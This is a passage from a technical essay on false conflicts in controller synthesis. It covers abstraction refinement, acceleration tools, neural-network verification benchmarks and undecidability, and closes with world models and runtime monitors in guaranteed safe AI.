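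### Requirements with a numerical threshold

The loop also works for requirements that set a minimum average reward. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012) covers games in which some moves are random. In these games, a counterexample is a strategy for the environment that keeps the controller's reward below the required level.

The abstraction is conservative about rewards as well as moves, because it gives each cell the lowest reward of any state in it. The refinement can therefore split a cell by the moves its states allow or by their rewards. In an example with eleven states, the controller can guarantee an average reward of 0.7, but in one abstraction of the same game it can guarantee at most 0.15. If the requirement were an average of 0.5, that abstraction would produce a false conflict.

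Counterexample-guided refinement adds a feature of the problem only at the states where the plan needs it, so the abstraction can stay coarse everywhere else. Other planning methods add detail by tracking more features in every state.

### A counter that needs a new condition

For programs that compute with unlimited integers, engineers usually describe the cells with predicates, which are true-or-false conditions such as x < 10. The first predicates come from the specification, but they may not be enough.

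*Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories Using Abstraction Refinement* (Maderbacher and Bloem, 2021) gives a small example. An integer x starts anywhere from 0 to 9 and must stay in that range. At each step the controller either subtracts 1 from x or adds i, a number from 0 to 4 that the environment picks.

The specification contains four predicates: 0 ≤ x, x < 10, 0 ≤ i and i < 5. As long as nothing has gone wrong, all four are true, so a controller that can test only these predicates cannot tell where x lies between 0 and 9. Subtracting 1 could therefore take x below 0, and adding i could take it to 10 or more, so the lower and upper limits appear to conflict. A programmer would avoid the problem by testing whether x is at least 1, but that predicate is not in the specification.

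Maderbacher and Bloem's method can find it automatically. The method first replaces each predicate with an on/off variable that has no arithmetic meaning, and it lets the environment set these variables in any combination. It also replaces the controller's actions with on/off variables, which the controller sets. An existing synthesis tool then solves this purely logical game.

If the controller wins, its policy is correct, because a policy that wins when the environment can make any claim about x also wins when the claims must be true. If the environment wins, its counterstrategy may depend on claims that no real numbers can satisfy. The method checks this with an SMT solver, a program that can decide whether a set of arithmetic conditions can all be true at once.

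### Three kinds of impossible claim

The simplest error is a state that cannot exist. For example, if the environment sets both "x is at least 5" and "x is below 0" to true, the algorithm adds the assumption that these two predicates are never true together.

The second kind is a step that is impossible from every value. Suppose that in the environment's behavior x is at least 5, the controller adds 1 to x, and x is then below 5. Both states are possible on their own, but adding 1 can't lead from the first to the second. The algorithm adds the assumption that if x is at least 5 and the controller adds 1, x stays at least 5.

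The last kind is a step that is possible from some values but not others. For example, if x is negative and the controller adds 1, x can become 0, but only if it was −1. Because the step is sometimes possible, the algorithm can't simply forbid it. Instead it calculates the weakest precondition, which is the exact condition under which the action has the claimed result. Here that condition is x ≥ −1, which becomes a new predicate. The algorithm also adds the assumption that if x is below −1 and the controller adds 1, x stays negative.

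Adding a predicate splits a cell. Before the split, the environment could choose a negative x without fixing its exact value until after the controller had acted. With the new predicate, the environment must choose whether x is at least −1 before the controller acts.

The algorithm also generalizes each assumption. The SMT solver finds a small set of conditions that already contradict each other, and the algorithm drops the others from the assumption, so that one assumption can rule out many similar counterstrategies.

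### Five rounds for the counter

In the worked run for the counter, the logical game is unwinnable for the controller five times in a row, and each time the algorithm finds an impossible claim:

1. The environment claims that x is both below 0 and at least 10. The algorithm adds the assumption that x is always at least 0 or below 10.
2. The environment claims that x is below 10, that the controller subtracts 1, and that x is then at least 10. The algorithm adds that subtracting 1 from a number below 10 gives a number below 10.
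3. The environment claims that adding i makes a nonnegative x negative. The algorithm adds that this cannot happen.
4. The environment claims that x is within the limits, that the controller subtracts 1, and that x is then negative. This is possible, but only when x is 0. The algorithm adds the predicate x ≥ 1, and the assumption that subtracting 1 from such an x leaves it at or above 0.
5. The environment claims that x is at least 0 but below 1, and that adding i takes it to 10 or more. The algorithm adds that this cannot happen either.

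On the sixth attempt the controller wins. Its policy is to subtract 1 if x is at least 1 and to add i otherwise.

Before round 4, the algorithm uses only the specification's own predicates to remove claims that are impossible for every x. In round 4, the environment's plan is to make x negative if the controller subtracts, and to take it to 10 or more if the controller adds. The first requires x to be 0 and the second requires x to be at least 6, so no single x supports both branches. This is the same error as in the doubling example. Henzinger and colleagues' replay would find the contradiction between the branches directly. Maderbacher and Bloem's algorithm checks one step at a time, so it doesn't detect the contradiction, but it finds the predicate that the controller needs by working out when subtraction makes x negative.

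### Why no requirement becomes weaker

The algorithm changes the specification in every round without weakening the original requirements. Maderbacher and Bloem prove that every assumption it adds is already true in the arithmetic it uses. Under the new specification, the system must meet the original requirements if these assumptions hold. Since they always hold, exactly the same policies satisfy both specifications. In the counter example, x must still stay between 0 and 9 for every i from 0 to 4. If an engineer had instead assumed that i is never more than 1, the policy would be guaranteed to meet the requirements only if the environment kept i within that limit.

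The third and fifth assumptions in the worked run, as printed in the paper, omit the limits on i. Without those limits they are false, since adding 20 to 0 gives a number above 10. The omission is harmless here because the original specification already assumes that i is between 0 and 4. If someone later allowed larger values of i, these assumptions would have to state the limits, or the algorithm would have to derive the assumptions again.

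False assumptions can make impossible requirements look feasible. If the assumptions contradict each other, they can never all hold, so every policy satisfies the specification. In *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games (Full Version)*, Heim and Dimitrova (2026) discarded benchmarks that earlier researchers had translated by hand between tools, because some contained serious mistakes, including assumptions that could never be true.

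Because the algorithm checks states and steps separately, it can reject a genuine counterstrategy. In one of Maderbacher and Bloem's examples, a step would be impossible if x were 1, but x is always 0 when the environment takes that step. The algorithm rejects the step anyway and adds another true but unnecessary assumption. This can delay or prevent a proof that a conflict is real, but it can't make the algorithm miss a policy that works or approve a bad one.

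If the algorithm finds nothing wrong with a counterstrategy, the conflict is real. Suppose x starts at 0, the controller must add 1 at every step, and x must stay below 3. After two refinements, the algorithm has added the predicates x ≥ 2 and x ≥ 1. The environment's counterstrategy can then match what really happens as x counts up to 3, and the algorithm correctly reports that no policy exists.

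### How long the refinement takes

Maderbacher and Bloem tested their method on several small problems. In the extended counter, the controller adds or subtracts i, and whenever it switches between the two, it must keep its new choice for the next few steps (three in the rows shown here).

| Problem | Refinements | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Extended counter, x up to 100 | 9 | 2.9 s |
| Extended counter, x up to 1,000,000 | 9 | 3.0 s |
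| Elevator that visits every floor, 3 floors | 13 | 3.1 s |
| Elevator that visits every floor, 10 floors | 24 | 185 s |
| Elevator that answers requests, 4 floors | 5 | 3 min 37 s |
| Elevator that answers requests, 5 floors | 6 | 23 min 44 s |
| Sorting 3 numbers by swapping neighbours | 6 | 3.7 s |
| Sorting 4 numbers by swapping neighbours | 12 | 18 min 46 s |
| Sorting 5 numbers by swapping neighbours | more than 10 | no result after 13 h |
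| Two water tanks, levels within limits | 4 | 31 s |
| One water tank, must refill when low | 18 | 95 s |

The algorithm refines only after it finds the logical game infeasible. Every solved problem in the table therefore began with a false conflict, and for each the algorithm reached at least four such verdicts before it found a policy. This doesn't show that false conflicts are equally common elsewhere, because the first abstraction here contains no arithmetic and is unusually coarse.

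The size of the numbers hardly affects the running time. Raising the counter's limit from 100 to 1,000,000 adds a tenth of a second, because the predicates describe the range by its endpoints. Adding variables or floors increases the running time much more. Going from three to four numbers in the sorting problem only doubles the number of refinements, but it raises the average time per refinement from about 0.6 to about 94 seconds.

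The wording of the specification also affects how long the algorithm takes. For the elevator that answers requests, with three floors, the algorithm took less than a minute when the specification listed a separate requirement for each floor. It took 59 minutes and 14 refinements when the specification required only that the elevator keep completing requests. One likely reason is that the longer specification already contains a predicate for each floor, so the algorithm has fewer to discover. The specification for the simpler elevator problem also names every floor, and the algorithm needed no new predicates there.

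### Tools that accelerate instead of refining

Refinement works poorly on tasks that can take any number of steps. For example, if the controller must count down to 0 from an arbitrarily large integer, each new predicate may cover only one more starting value. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) divides the methods for systems with unlimited data into those that refine an abstraction and those that compute fixpoints.

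A fixpoint method works backwards from the goal. It finds all the states from which the controller can force the system to reach the goal in one step, adds them to the goal, and repeats until it finds no new states. The tool describes these sets exactly with formulas, so it doesn't group winning and losing states in one cell and can't produce a false conflict in that way. But the method may never finish. In the countdown, it would find the starting value 1, then 2, then 3, and so on.

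Acceleration replaces this endless sequence with a single proof. If the controller can lower the number by at least 1 at every step, it can bring the number to 0 from any starting value, so the tool can add all those values at once.

*Issy* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2025) presents a tool of this kind and compares the main alternatives. Maderbacher and Bloem's tool Raboniel refines an abstraction and cannot handle loops that have no fixed limit. The tool sweap also uses refinement, but it can handle these loops because it has an additional kind of refinement for goals the system must eventually reach. To find a proof for acceleration, Issy looks for variables that could make progress, then checks whether the controller can keep reducing the distance to the goal.

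In Heim and Dimitrova's tests, each tool had 20 minutes per problem. Issy's best single configuration solved 89 of 95 problems written as games. For problems written in temporal logic, the best configuration used a different setting and solved 73 of 102. Heim and Dimitrova report that Issy mostly outperformed the other tools, but the comparison somewhat favours Issy because it counts the fastest of up to four Issy configurations for each problem. Issy also had to decide only whether a policy exists, while sweap had to construct one.

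Finding that a specification is feasible does not always give an engineer a program that satisfies it. Issy produced programs for 106 of the 130 specifications that the same method had found feasible. For the other 24, the false conflict is gone, but the engineer still has no program.

The method in Heim and Dimitrova's 2026 paper builds complicated proofs out of simpler ones. In one example, the controller has to bring an integer y down to 0 or below. It may lower y by 1 when another integer, x, is at most 0 or when the environment permits it, but the environment then resets x to any value. At other times the controller can only lower x. The environment can prolong this by choosing large values for x, but not forever, because x can fall only a finite number of times before it reaches 0, and y never rises. The new method finds this argument by combining a proof about y with a proof about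 x. Earlier tools had to find the whole argument at once and failed.

They then compared six configurations on 239 problems from the literature, again with 20 minutes for each:

| Tool | Approach | Problems it could attempt | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | acceleration with combined proofs | 239 | 195 |
| Issy | acceleration | 239 | 191 |
| Issy without acceleration | plain fixpoints | 239 | 113 |
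| MuVal | constraint solving | 239 | 84 |
| Syntheos | abstraction | 180 | 47 |
| sweap | abstraction with refinement | 206 | 20 |

The two versions of Issy give the most reliable comparison because they use the same program and input. Switching acceleration off reduces the number of solved problems from 191 to 113. The new method solves only four more problems overall, but it solves 13 that no other method solved.

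The low figures for the two abstraction tools are harder to interpret. Heim and Dimitrova translated problems automatically into the other tools' formats, and sweap does not accept unlimited numbers as inputs or outputs. The translation had to spread each of these numbers over several steps, which can slow the tool down. Sweap also stopped without a result on 127 problems, a category that includes program errors and running out of memory. Heim and Dimitrova left out Raboniel because Issy had already outperformed it. The results support acceleration for problems with unlimited loops, but they do not show that refinement is generally the weaker approach. Issy already contains some methods for simplifying problems, and Heim and Dimitrova expect that adding abstraction would help it scale.

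Similar proofs can also show that a conflict is real. *Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which Cinderella has five buckets in a circle. In each round, her stepmother distributes one litre of water among them, and Cinderella then empties two neighbouring buckets. Cinderella is the controller, her stepmother is the environment, and the safety requirement is that no bucket ever overflows.

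For any capacity below 2 litres, the stepmother can force an overflow, so the requirement is infeasible. To prove this, the tool assigns a number to each state. The number falls by at least 1 whichever buckets Cinderella empties, and the stepmother always has a move that also lowers it by at least 1. Since the number stays at or above 0 until a bucket overflows, it can't keep falling forever, and a bucket must eventually overflow.

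Earlier tools had proved that no policy exists only for particular capacities, first up to 1.4 litres, then 1.7, and later 2 − 10⁻²⁰. The new proof covers every capacity below 2. An engineer with only a refinement tool might keep splitting cells in search of a policy for a capacity of 1.99, but the proof shows that none exists. The automatic method works only for games whose rules are polynomial formulas and in which one player tries to reach a goal.

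## What does precision cost, and does refinement always end?

Refinement removes a false conflict by adding detail, and the verifier has to check all of it. A false conflict can therefore remain just because removing it would take too much computation. For some systems, refinement can also go on forever, even though a safe policy exists.

### The number of cells

A uniform grid with k cells along each of n dimensions has kⁿ cells. With ten cells per dimension, the grid has 100 cells for a system with two state variables and a trillion for a system with twelve. Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ, which is 4 in two dimensions and 4,096 in twelve.

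The verifier also has to calculate where the system can go from each cell under each control input. *Compositional abstraction refinement for control synthesis* counts these calculations for a building with eight separately ventilated rooms. Each room has five ventilation settings, so there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. The finest cells in the experiment divide each room's temperature range into 80 steps, so a full grid of them would have 80⁸ cells, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁵. One calculation for each combination in each cell makes 6.55 × 10²⁰ calculations, which would take about 20,000 years at a billion per second.

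### Boxes, octagons and polyhedra

A verifier can also gain precision by enclosing the possible states in a shape that fits them more closely. A box, the shape used in interval arithmetic, gives a lower and an upper bound for each variable. An octagon adds bounds on the sum and the difference of any two variables. A polyhedron can use any linear inequality in any number of variables.

In the earlier example of two pipes that share one litre of water, boxes created a false conflict because they lost the link between the two flows. An octagon can encode that the two flows add up to 1, which removes the conflict. With three pipes the conflict comes back, because an octagon can't bound the sum of three flows directly. It can only cap the sum of each pair at 1. This allows any total from 0, when all three flows are 0, to 1.5, when each is 0.5. To keep the tank between 1.2 and 2.5 litres for every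 allowed total, the controller would have to add at least 1.2 litres and at most 1. A polyhedron can fix the total at exactly 1, so the controller can add any amount from 0.2 to 1.5 litres.

| Shape | Numbers to store for 100 variables | Total flow from three pipes |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 200 | 0 to 3 |
| Octagon | up to 20,000 | 0 to 1.5 |
| Polyhedron | no fixed limit | exactly 1 |

Precision takes time as well as memory. With octagons, the verifier has to combine bounds to find the ones they imply. For example, if x − y is at most 1 and y − z is at most 2, then x − z is at most 3. The usual algorithm does this in time proportional to the cube of the number of variables. Polyhedra can take exponential time, because many operations need both the faces and the corners of the shape. A cube in 100 dimensions has 200 faces but 2¹⁰⁰ corners, or about 10³⁰.

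The right shape also depends on the system. When the square turns by 45 degrees at each step, octagons fit it exactly, so they avoid the growth seen with boxes. If it turns by 30 degrees instead, octagons also grow, by about 7% per step in the long run, while boxes grow by 37%.

### Exact answers for neural networks

Once the verifier fixes whether each ReLU passes its input on or outputs 0, the network is linear and easy to check. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these states, or about 10⁹⁰, although many can't occur for the inputs in question.

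No shortcut is likely to work for all networks, because exact verification can solve 3-SAT, a classic hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe test problems that encode such formulas as networks. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one layer of c + 2v ReLUs and two outputs.

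A ReLU network can encode a 3-SAT formula, with one input per variable ranging from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For the clause "a or b or not c", the network computes ReLU(c − a − b), which for inputs of 0 and 1 is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these values, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The second output is the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring the sum to be at most 0 rules out intermediate values. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some choice of inputs makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A fast exact verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

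Most tools therefore use branch-and-bound, which tries to avoid checking every combination. The tool first computes quick bounds for the whole input region and stops if they prove the requirement. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, either by dividing the input region or by treating one ReLU's on and off cases separately, and bounds each part again. It does not need to split parts it has already proved safe, and it can stop as soon as it finds a real counterexample.

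A single split is enough to prove that the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has a positive output for x between −0.75 and 0.75. Without a split, plain intervals give a lower bound of −0.5, which is too low. If the tool splits the region at 0, one of the two ReLUs outputs zero throughout each half, and the bound rises to the true minimum of 0.25. The same split works for every radius below 1. The theorem that intervals can't certify any ReLU network for this task applies only when the verifier bounds each region without splitting it.

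### Results from the 2026 competition

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, which ranged in size from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Time limits averaged about 140 seconds per problem, ranging from 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the largest network.

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Not solved |
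|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (first place) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 (6%) |
| Vibecheck (second) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 265 (8%) |
| PyRAT (third) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 694 (21%) |
| SuperSimple (ninth) | 544 | 1,007 | 1,822 (54%) |

SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and computes bounds, but it never branches, or splits a problem into smaller cases. It found almost as many counterexamples as the winner but only about a quarter as many proofs. Part of the gap arose because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and attempted fewer problem sets. Still, the comparison suggests that branching mostly helps with proofs, and false conflicts arise when a proof is missing.

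The winner's 6% is not an estimate for neural networks in general, because the participants vote on which problems go into the main track. It also doesn't measure progress from year to year, because the main track had 24 problem sets in 2026 but only 16 in 2025, the round described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

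Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. One of the 2026 problem sets comes from a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. The program takes ReLUs that are always on or always off for the inputs in question and changes the network so that the verifier has to check both cases.

Another set comes from image classifiers whose designers trained them to be easy to verify. Before the competition, the proposer of this set ran α,β-CROWN on six such networks with 10,000 images each and allowed 1,000 seconds per image. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, which adds up to about 35 days of computing without an answer. Two of the networks classify small colour images from CIFAR-10, with the same limit on how far an attacker may change each pixel:

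| Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wide network is more accurate, but α,β-CROWN proved it robust on fewer images.

Suppose a designer requires an accuracy of at least 85% and robustness on at least 65% of the images. The standard network fails the accuracy requirement, and the verifier α,β-CROWN can't prove that the wide network meets the robustness requirement, so the two requirements appear to conflict. But α,β-CROWN timed out on some images after 1,000 seconds each, and if the wide network is robust on all of those, it is robust on 74.61% of the images in total. Whether the requirements conflict for these networks therefore depends on the images where the verifier timed out.

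### Looking closely only where it matters

Most of a region usually doesn't need a fine grid. A robot may need centimetre precision when it passes through a doorway, but not in the middle of an empty hall. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2019) uses several grids, or layers, for the same region. Cell width and time step both double from each layer to the next coarser one. Earlier methods also combined layers, but they calculated every transition in every layer before looking for a controller. The lazy method calculates transitions only when the search needs them.

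If the requirement is to avoid a danger, the search works like this:

1. In the coarsest layer, find the cells from which some control input avoids the danger for one time step.
2. Treat the other cells as undecided, and calculate transitions for them in the next finer layer. Repeat this down to the finest layer.
3. Give up only the states that fail in every layer. Add them to the danger and start again with the coarsest layer, until nothing changes.

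If the system also has to reach a goal, the search works backwards from the goal. It calculates finer transitions only at the frontier, the cells from which the system could reach the winning region within a few steps if the environment cooperated. This optimistic assumption is harmless because it only determines which cells the search examines, and a cell still has to pass the pessimistic test before it counts as winning.

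Hsu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, despite disturbances. A single fine grid took 3,408 seconds. Three layers with all transitions calculated in advance took 2,701 seconds. Building the grids took 2,628 of those seconds and finding the controller took only 73, so a faster search would have saved little time. The lazy method took 609 seconds in total.

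The lazy method's advantage shrinks as the surroundings become more crowded. With 20 obstacles, the vehicle needed precision everywhere, and the lazy method was slightly slower than the one that calculated everything in advance. The lazy method is guaranteed to find a controller whenever the finest layer has one, but if that layer is too coarse, it reports the same false conflict that a single grid would, and does so sooner.

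### Dividing the system into parts

The study of the eight-room building saves work by following a fixed plan for cooling the rooms, so it refines only the cells that the plan visits. It also saves work by dividing the building into five parts and looking for a controller for each.

The algorithm works backwards through the plan. In the part with rooms 7 and 8, both temperatures have to fall from 28–30 °C to 20–22 °C in four half-hour steps. No single setting takes the whole 22–24 °C cell to the goal, so the algorithm cuts the cell into four pieces, one of which works. It then moves back to the 24–26 °C cell, but no piece of that cell can reach the one good piece. This step looks impossible because the 22–24 °C cell is still divided too coarsely. The algorithm returns to that cell and cuts each of the three failed pieces into four. Five of the twelve new pieces work, and they make the target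 large enough for the whole 24–26 °C cell to reach.

The numbers of calculations differ enormously:

| | Whole building at once | Five parts |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 6.55 × 10²⁰ | 544,000 |
| Refinement along the plan | at most 6.74 × 10¹⁵ | 9,933 |

With both refinement and the division into five parts, a laptop found the controllers in 36 seconds. With refinement alone, the algorithm had no result after 64 hours. The figures for the whole building are calculated, assuming that it would need cells as fine as the finest in the five parts. It might need fewer cells, because a model of the whole building is more accurate than five partial models.

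This loss of accuracy can cancel the savings. The more the parts affect each other, the more refinement each one needs. In the experiment, the part that needed the most refinement contained room 6, which gets a quarter of its ventilation from a fan that another part controls. The method therefore suits large systems whose parts affect each other only weakly.

### Why no method always finishes

If a system has finitely many states, refinement has to end, because at worst every state gets its own cell. A system with unbounded numbers has no such stopping point, and Maderbacher and Bloem prove that their synthesis problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every specification in their language.

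The proof uses a two-counter machine, a very simple computer with two registers that can each hold a whole number of any size. Its programs use three kinds of instructions: add 1 to a register, subtract 1 from a register, and jump to another line if a register is 0. The machine can still carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually halts.

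Maderbacher and Bloem turn such a program into a specification with three variables, one for the current line and one for each register. The controller must carry out the instruction on the current line at every step, and it must eventually reach the last line. These two requirements are compatible exactly when the program halts. A synthesis method that always gave the right answer could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

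The environment has no choices in this proof, and the controller can only follow the program, so the difficulty does not come from an opponent's choices. Chatterjee and colleagues likewise note that games with infinitely many states are undecidable even when one player never has more than one option. They contrast these with games with finitely many states, which an algorithm can solve in time proportional to their size.

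Undecidability doesn't rule out solving any particular specification, but refinement can run forever even on easy ones. For example, when the specification is to count down from an arbitrarily large number, Maderbacher and Bloem's loop keeps adding the predicates x ≥ 1, x ≥ 2 and so on.

The loop can also run forever on a real conflict. Suppose x starts at 1 and must eventually be 0, but the controller has to add 1 at every step. This is impossible, but the loop keeps adding predicates such as x = −1 and x = −2. The single predicate x > 1 would be enough for a proof, because x is above 1 after the first step and stays there. An engineer who watched only the growing list of predicates could not tell which of the two specifications was feasible.

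Other kinds of proof also fail for some games that the player can win. Chatterjee and colleagues' proof for the Cinderella game relied on a number that falls by at least 1 at every step. In another of their examples, the opponent first picks any number x, and the player then subtracts 1 from it at every step. The player always gets below 0 eventually, but no proof of this kind exists. The number for the starting state would have to be at least as large as the number of steps to come, and the opponent can make the game take as many steps as it likes.

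### Specifications with a margin

Refinement can also fail to end in a system with a single variable between 0 and 1. One such system is the earlier doubling example, where the next value is 2x − u, but with x kept between 0 and 1 and the controller limited to u = 0 or u = 1. A safe policy is to choose u = 0 when x is at most 0.5 and u = 1 otherwise.

Suppose the verifier always cuts cells into three equal parts. The middle cell then always has 0.5 in its interior, and no action is safe for it, because u = 0 sends its upper part above 1 and u = 1 sends its lower part below 0. The other cells also fail, because the next values from a cell spread over twice its width, which lets the environment reach more and more cells until it reaches the middle one. The verifier finds no controller however often it cuts. It would have found the policy at once if it had cut the interval in half.

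But this policy has no margin, so even tiny disturbances would make it fail. They could gradually push the system close to 0.5, where neither action would be safe. The original example, with x between 0 and 2 and a choice of u = 0, 1 or 2, does have a margin. From any start between 0.25 and 1.75, the controller can keep x in that range even if a disturbance shifts it by up to 0.25 at every step.

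A margin guarantees that a fine enough grid will work. Suppose a policy stays safe despite a disturbance of up to δ at each step, and one step increases the distance between two states by at most a factor of L. Suppose also that the permitted region consists of whole cells of width w. Let the verifier give each cell the action that the policy would choose at its centre. Every state in the cell is within w/2 of the centre, so its next state is within Lw/2 of the centre's next state. The centre of the new cell is at most another w/2 away. Moving from centre to centre is therefore like following the policy with a disturbance of at most (L + 1)w/2. The policy can handle this if

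w ≤ 2δ / (L + 1).

In the original doubling example, L is 2 and δ is 0.25, so w can be up to 1/6. Two cells were enough there because the cut was well placed, but with twelve or more equal cells, the placement of the cuts no longer matters.

This argument covers one variable. Li and Liu's work on robustly complete control synthesis covers the general case, where a fine enough grid will show that a specification is feasible if it stays feasible under a small extra disturbance. Their argument relies on a bounded region and a known limit on how fast states can move apart. If the controls form a continuous range, the engineer's list of controls also has to be fine enough.

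The guarantee can require a very large grid. If each of six variables ranges from 0 to 1, L is 2 and the margin is 0.01, the formula gives 150 cells per dimension, or about 11 trillion in total. It also provides no stopping point, because nobody knows the margin in advance. But an engineer can choose a value of δ and search on a grid fine enough for it. If the search fails, no policy has a margin of δ, although one with a smaller margin may still exist.

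The delta-decision procedures of Gao, Avigad and Clarke give answers of this kind for formulas about real numbers. Calculating a quantity to more and more digits can eventually confirm that it is positive, if it is, but may never confirm that it is exactly 0. The procedures therefore report either that the formula is true or that it becomes false when all its inequalities are tightened by δ. They require every variable to have a bounded range and every function to be computable to any accuracy. Close to the boundary, both answers can be correct. For the policy without a margin, the second answer is correct for every positive δ, so making δ smaller never forces the procedure to report that a safe policy exists.

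The organisers of the neural-network competition faced the same ambiguity. In earlier rounds, they accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could then prove a property while another found a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if, when the organisers run the network, it satisfies the specification exactly. A tool still gets full points for a counterexample whose outputs miss the specification by no more than 0.0001.

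### When the time runs out

A timeout means "unknown", and the competition scores the two the same. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. An engineer who records a timeout as "infeasible" is guessing, and would be wrong about the number that only has to count down and the policy that cutting into thirds never finds.

More time can reduce only the part of a conflict that comes from approximation. For the patient whose clearance lies between 1 and 2.2, finer categories can lower the minimum dose from 25 to 22 but no further, so it stays above the maximum of 20. Only another blood test, or a policy that adjusts the dose to the measured drug level, can resolve the remaining conflict.

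## How does the problem arise in guaranteed safe AI?

Guaranteed safe AI puts a verifier between an AI system and the world. The AI proposes an action or a policy, and the proposal takes effect only if the verifier can show that it meets the safety specification in the world model. A false conflict in this design means the verifier rejects every proposal, including the safe ones.

The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues makes such conflicts likely. Under it, engineers should model all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that matter to the specification, and over-approximate them conservatively "if feasible". The list of relevant effects is short for a thermostat, but for a system that manages a power grid it includes what customers, traders and attackers might do. Each effect that nobody can predict exactly enters the model as a range of possibilities, and each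 range can rule out more policies.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the AI's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which engineers test against models written by people |
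| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world |

Levels 0 and 5 both use no model, but for opposite reasons. At level 5, the set S contains every possible world, so C(S), the set of policies that pass in all of them, is as small as possible. Some requirements still have solutions. A sorting program can return its input in the right order whatever the world is like, because the requirement concerns only the program's input and output. But the requirement "The robot never injures anyone" has no solution, because for any action, including standing still, there is a conceivable world in which an injury follows.

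At level 4, the problem comes mainly from approximation. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this level to require immense computation and suggest building the model from approximate modules, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. Even perfect knowledge of physics would leave some things unknown, such as whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

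An engineer can mix levels within one system, with a strict treatment of the sensors and a weaker model of the people around them.

### People as sets of possible behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. They propose a nondeterministic model instead. It lists a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the guarantee has to hold for every combination of these behaviours.

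Suppose a delivery robot must leave a station hall through one of five gates within a minute, without pushing past anyone. Five people stand nearby, and the model allows each to stay put or to step into any gate and remain there. In one permitted combination, they block all five gates, so no policy can guarantee that the robot gets out, even though each person can block only one.

The set may also contain random behaviours, so the engineer can use evidence about how people behave. If each person independently steps into a gate with probability at most one half, the chance that all five gates are occupied is at most 1/32, or about 3%. The verifier could then certify that at least one gate is free at least 96% of the time. Without evidence for these assumptions, the conflict is ignorance-induced.

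If a model includes a large enough set of possibilities, even a robot that is switched off can violate a safety requirement. For example, if the model includes a person who runs into the robot on purpose, no policy can guarantee "never touch a person".

### A guarantee that shrinks with every step

The world model may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for discounting the guarantee. Suppose a policy provably meets the specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step. Then we should believe that the policy meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

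(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ gives 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the specification requires 99%, the verifier can't certify any policy, because the formula doesn't depend on the policy. Even a perfect proof about a very careful policy yields 37%, so searching for a better policy won't help.

The true risk could be much lower, because the rule treats every error in the model as if it led to a violation, when many errors are harmless. If errors are as frequent as the bound allows, the policy fails in about 0.1% of runs when only one error in a thousand leads to a violation, and in 63% when every error does. The value of ε is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the 37% which is closer to the truth.

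The result also depends on how errors cluster. To get 37%, the engineer has to assume that after any sequence of correct steps, the next step is wrong with a probability of at most 0.001. If 0.001 is only the overall error rate at each step, the errors could fall in different runs. Boole's inequality then bounds the probability of at least one error in a run by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which guarantees nothing. But if the model is always right or wrong for a whole run, it is right throughout 99.9% of runs. An engineer who knows that errors cluster this way and still uses the 37% has an approximation-induced conflict.

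For a guarantee of 99% with ε = 0.001, the run can last only 10 steps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. Splitting the run is not enough by itself, because the 99% guarantees for a hundred ten-step periods multiply to 37% again. The model's errors also have to be caught during the run, so they propose a monitor that compares the model with what happens, and a backup system that takes over when the two disagree.

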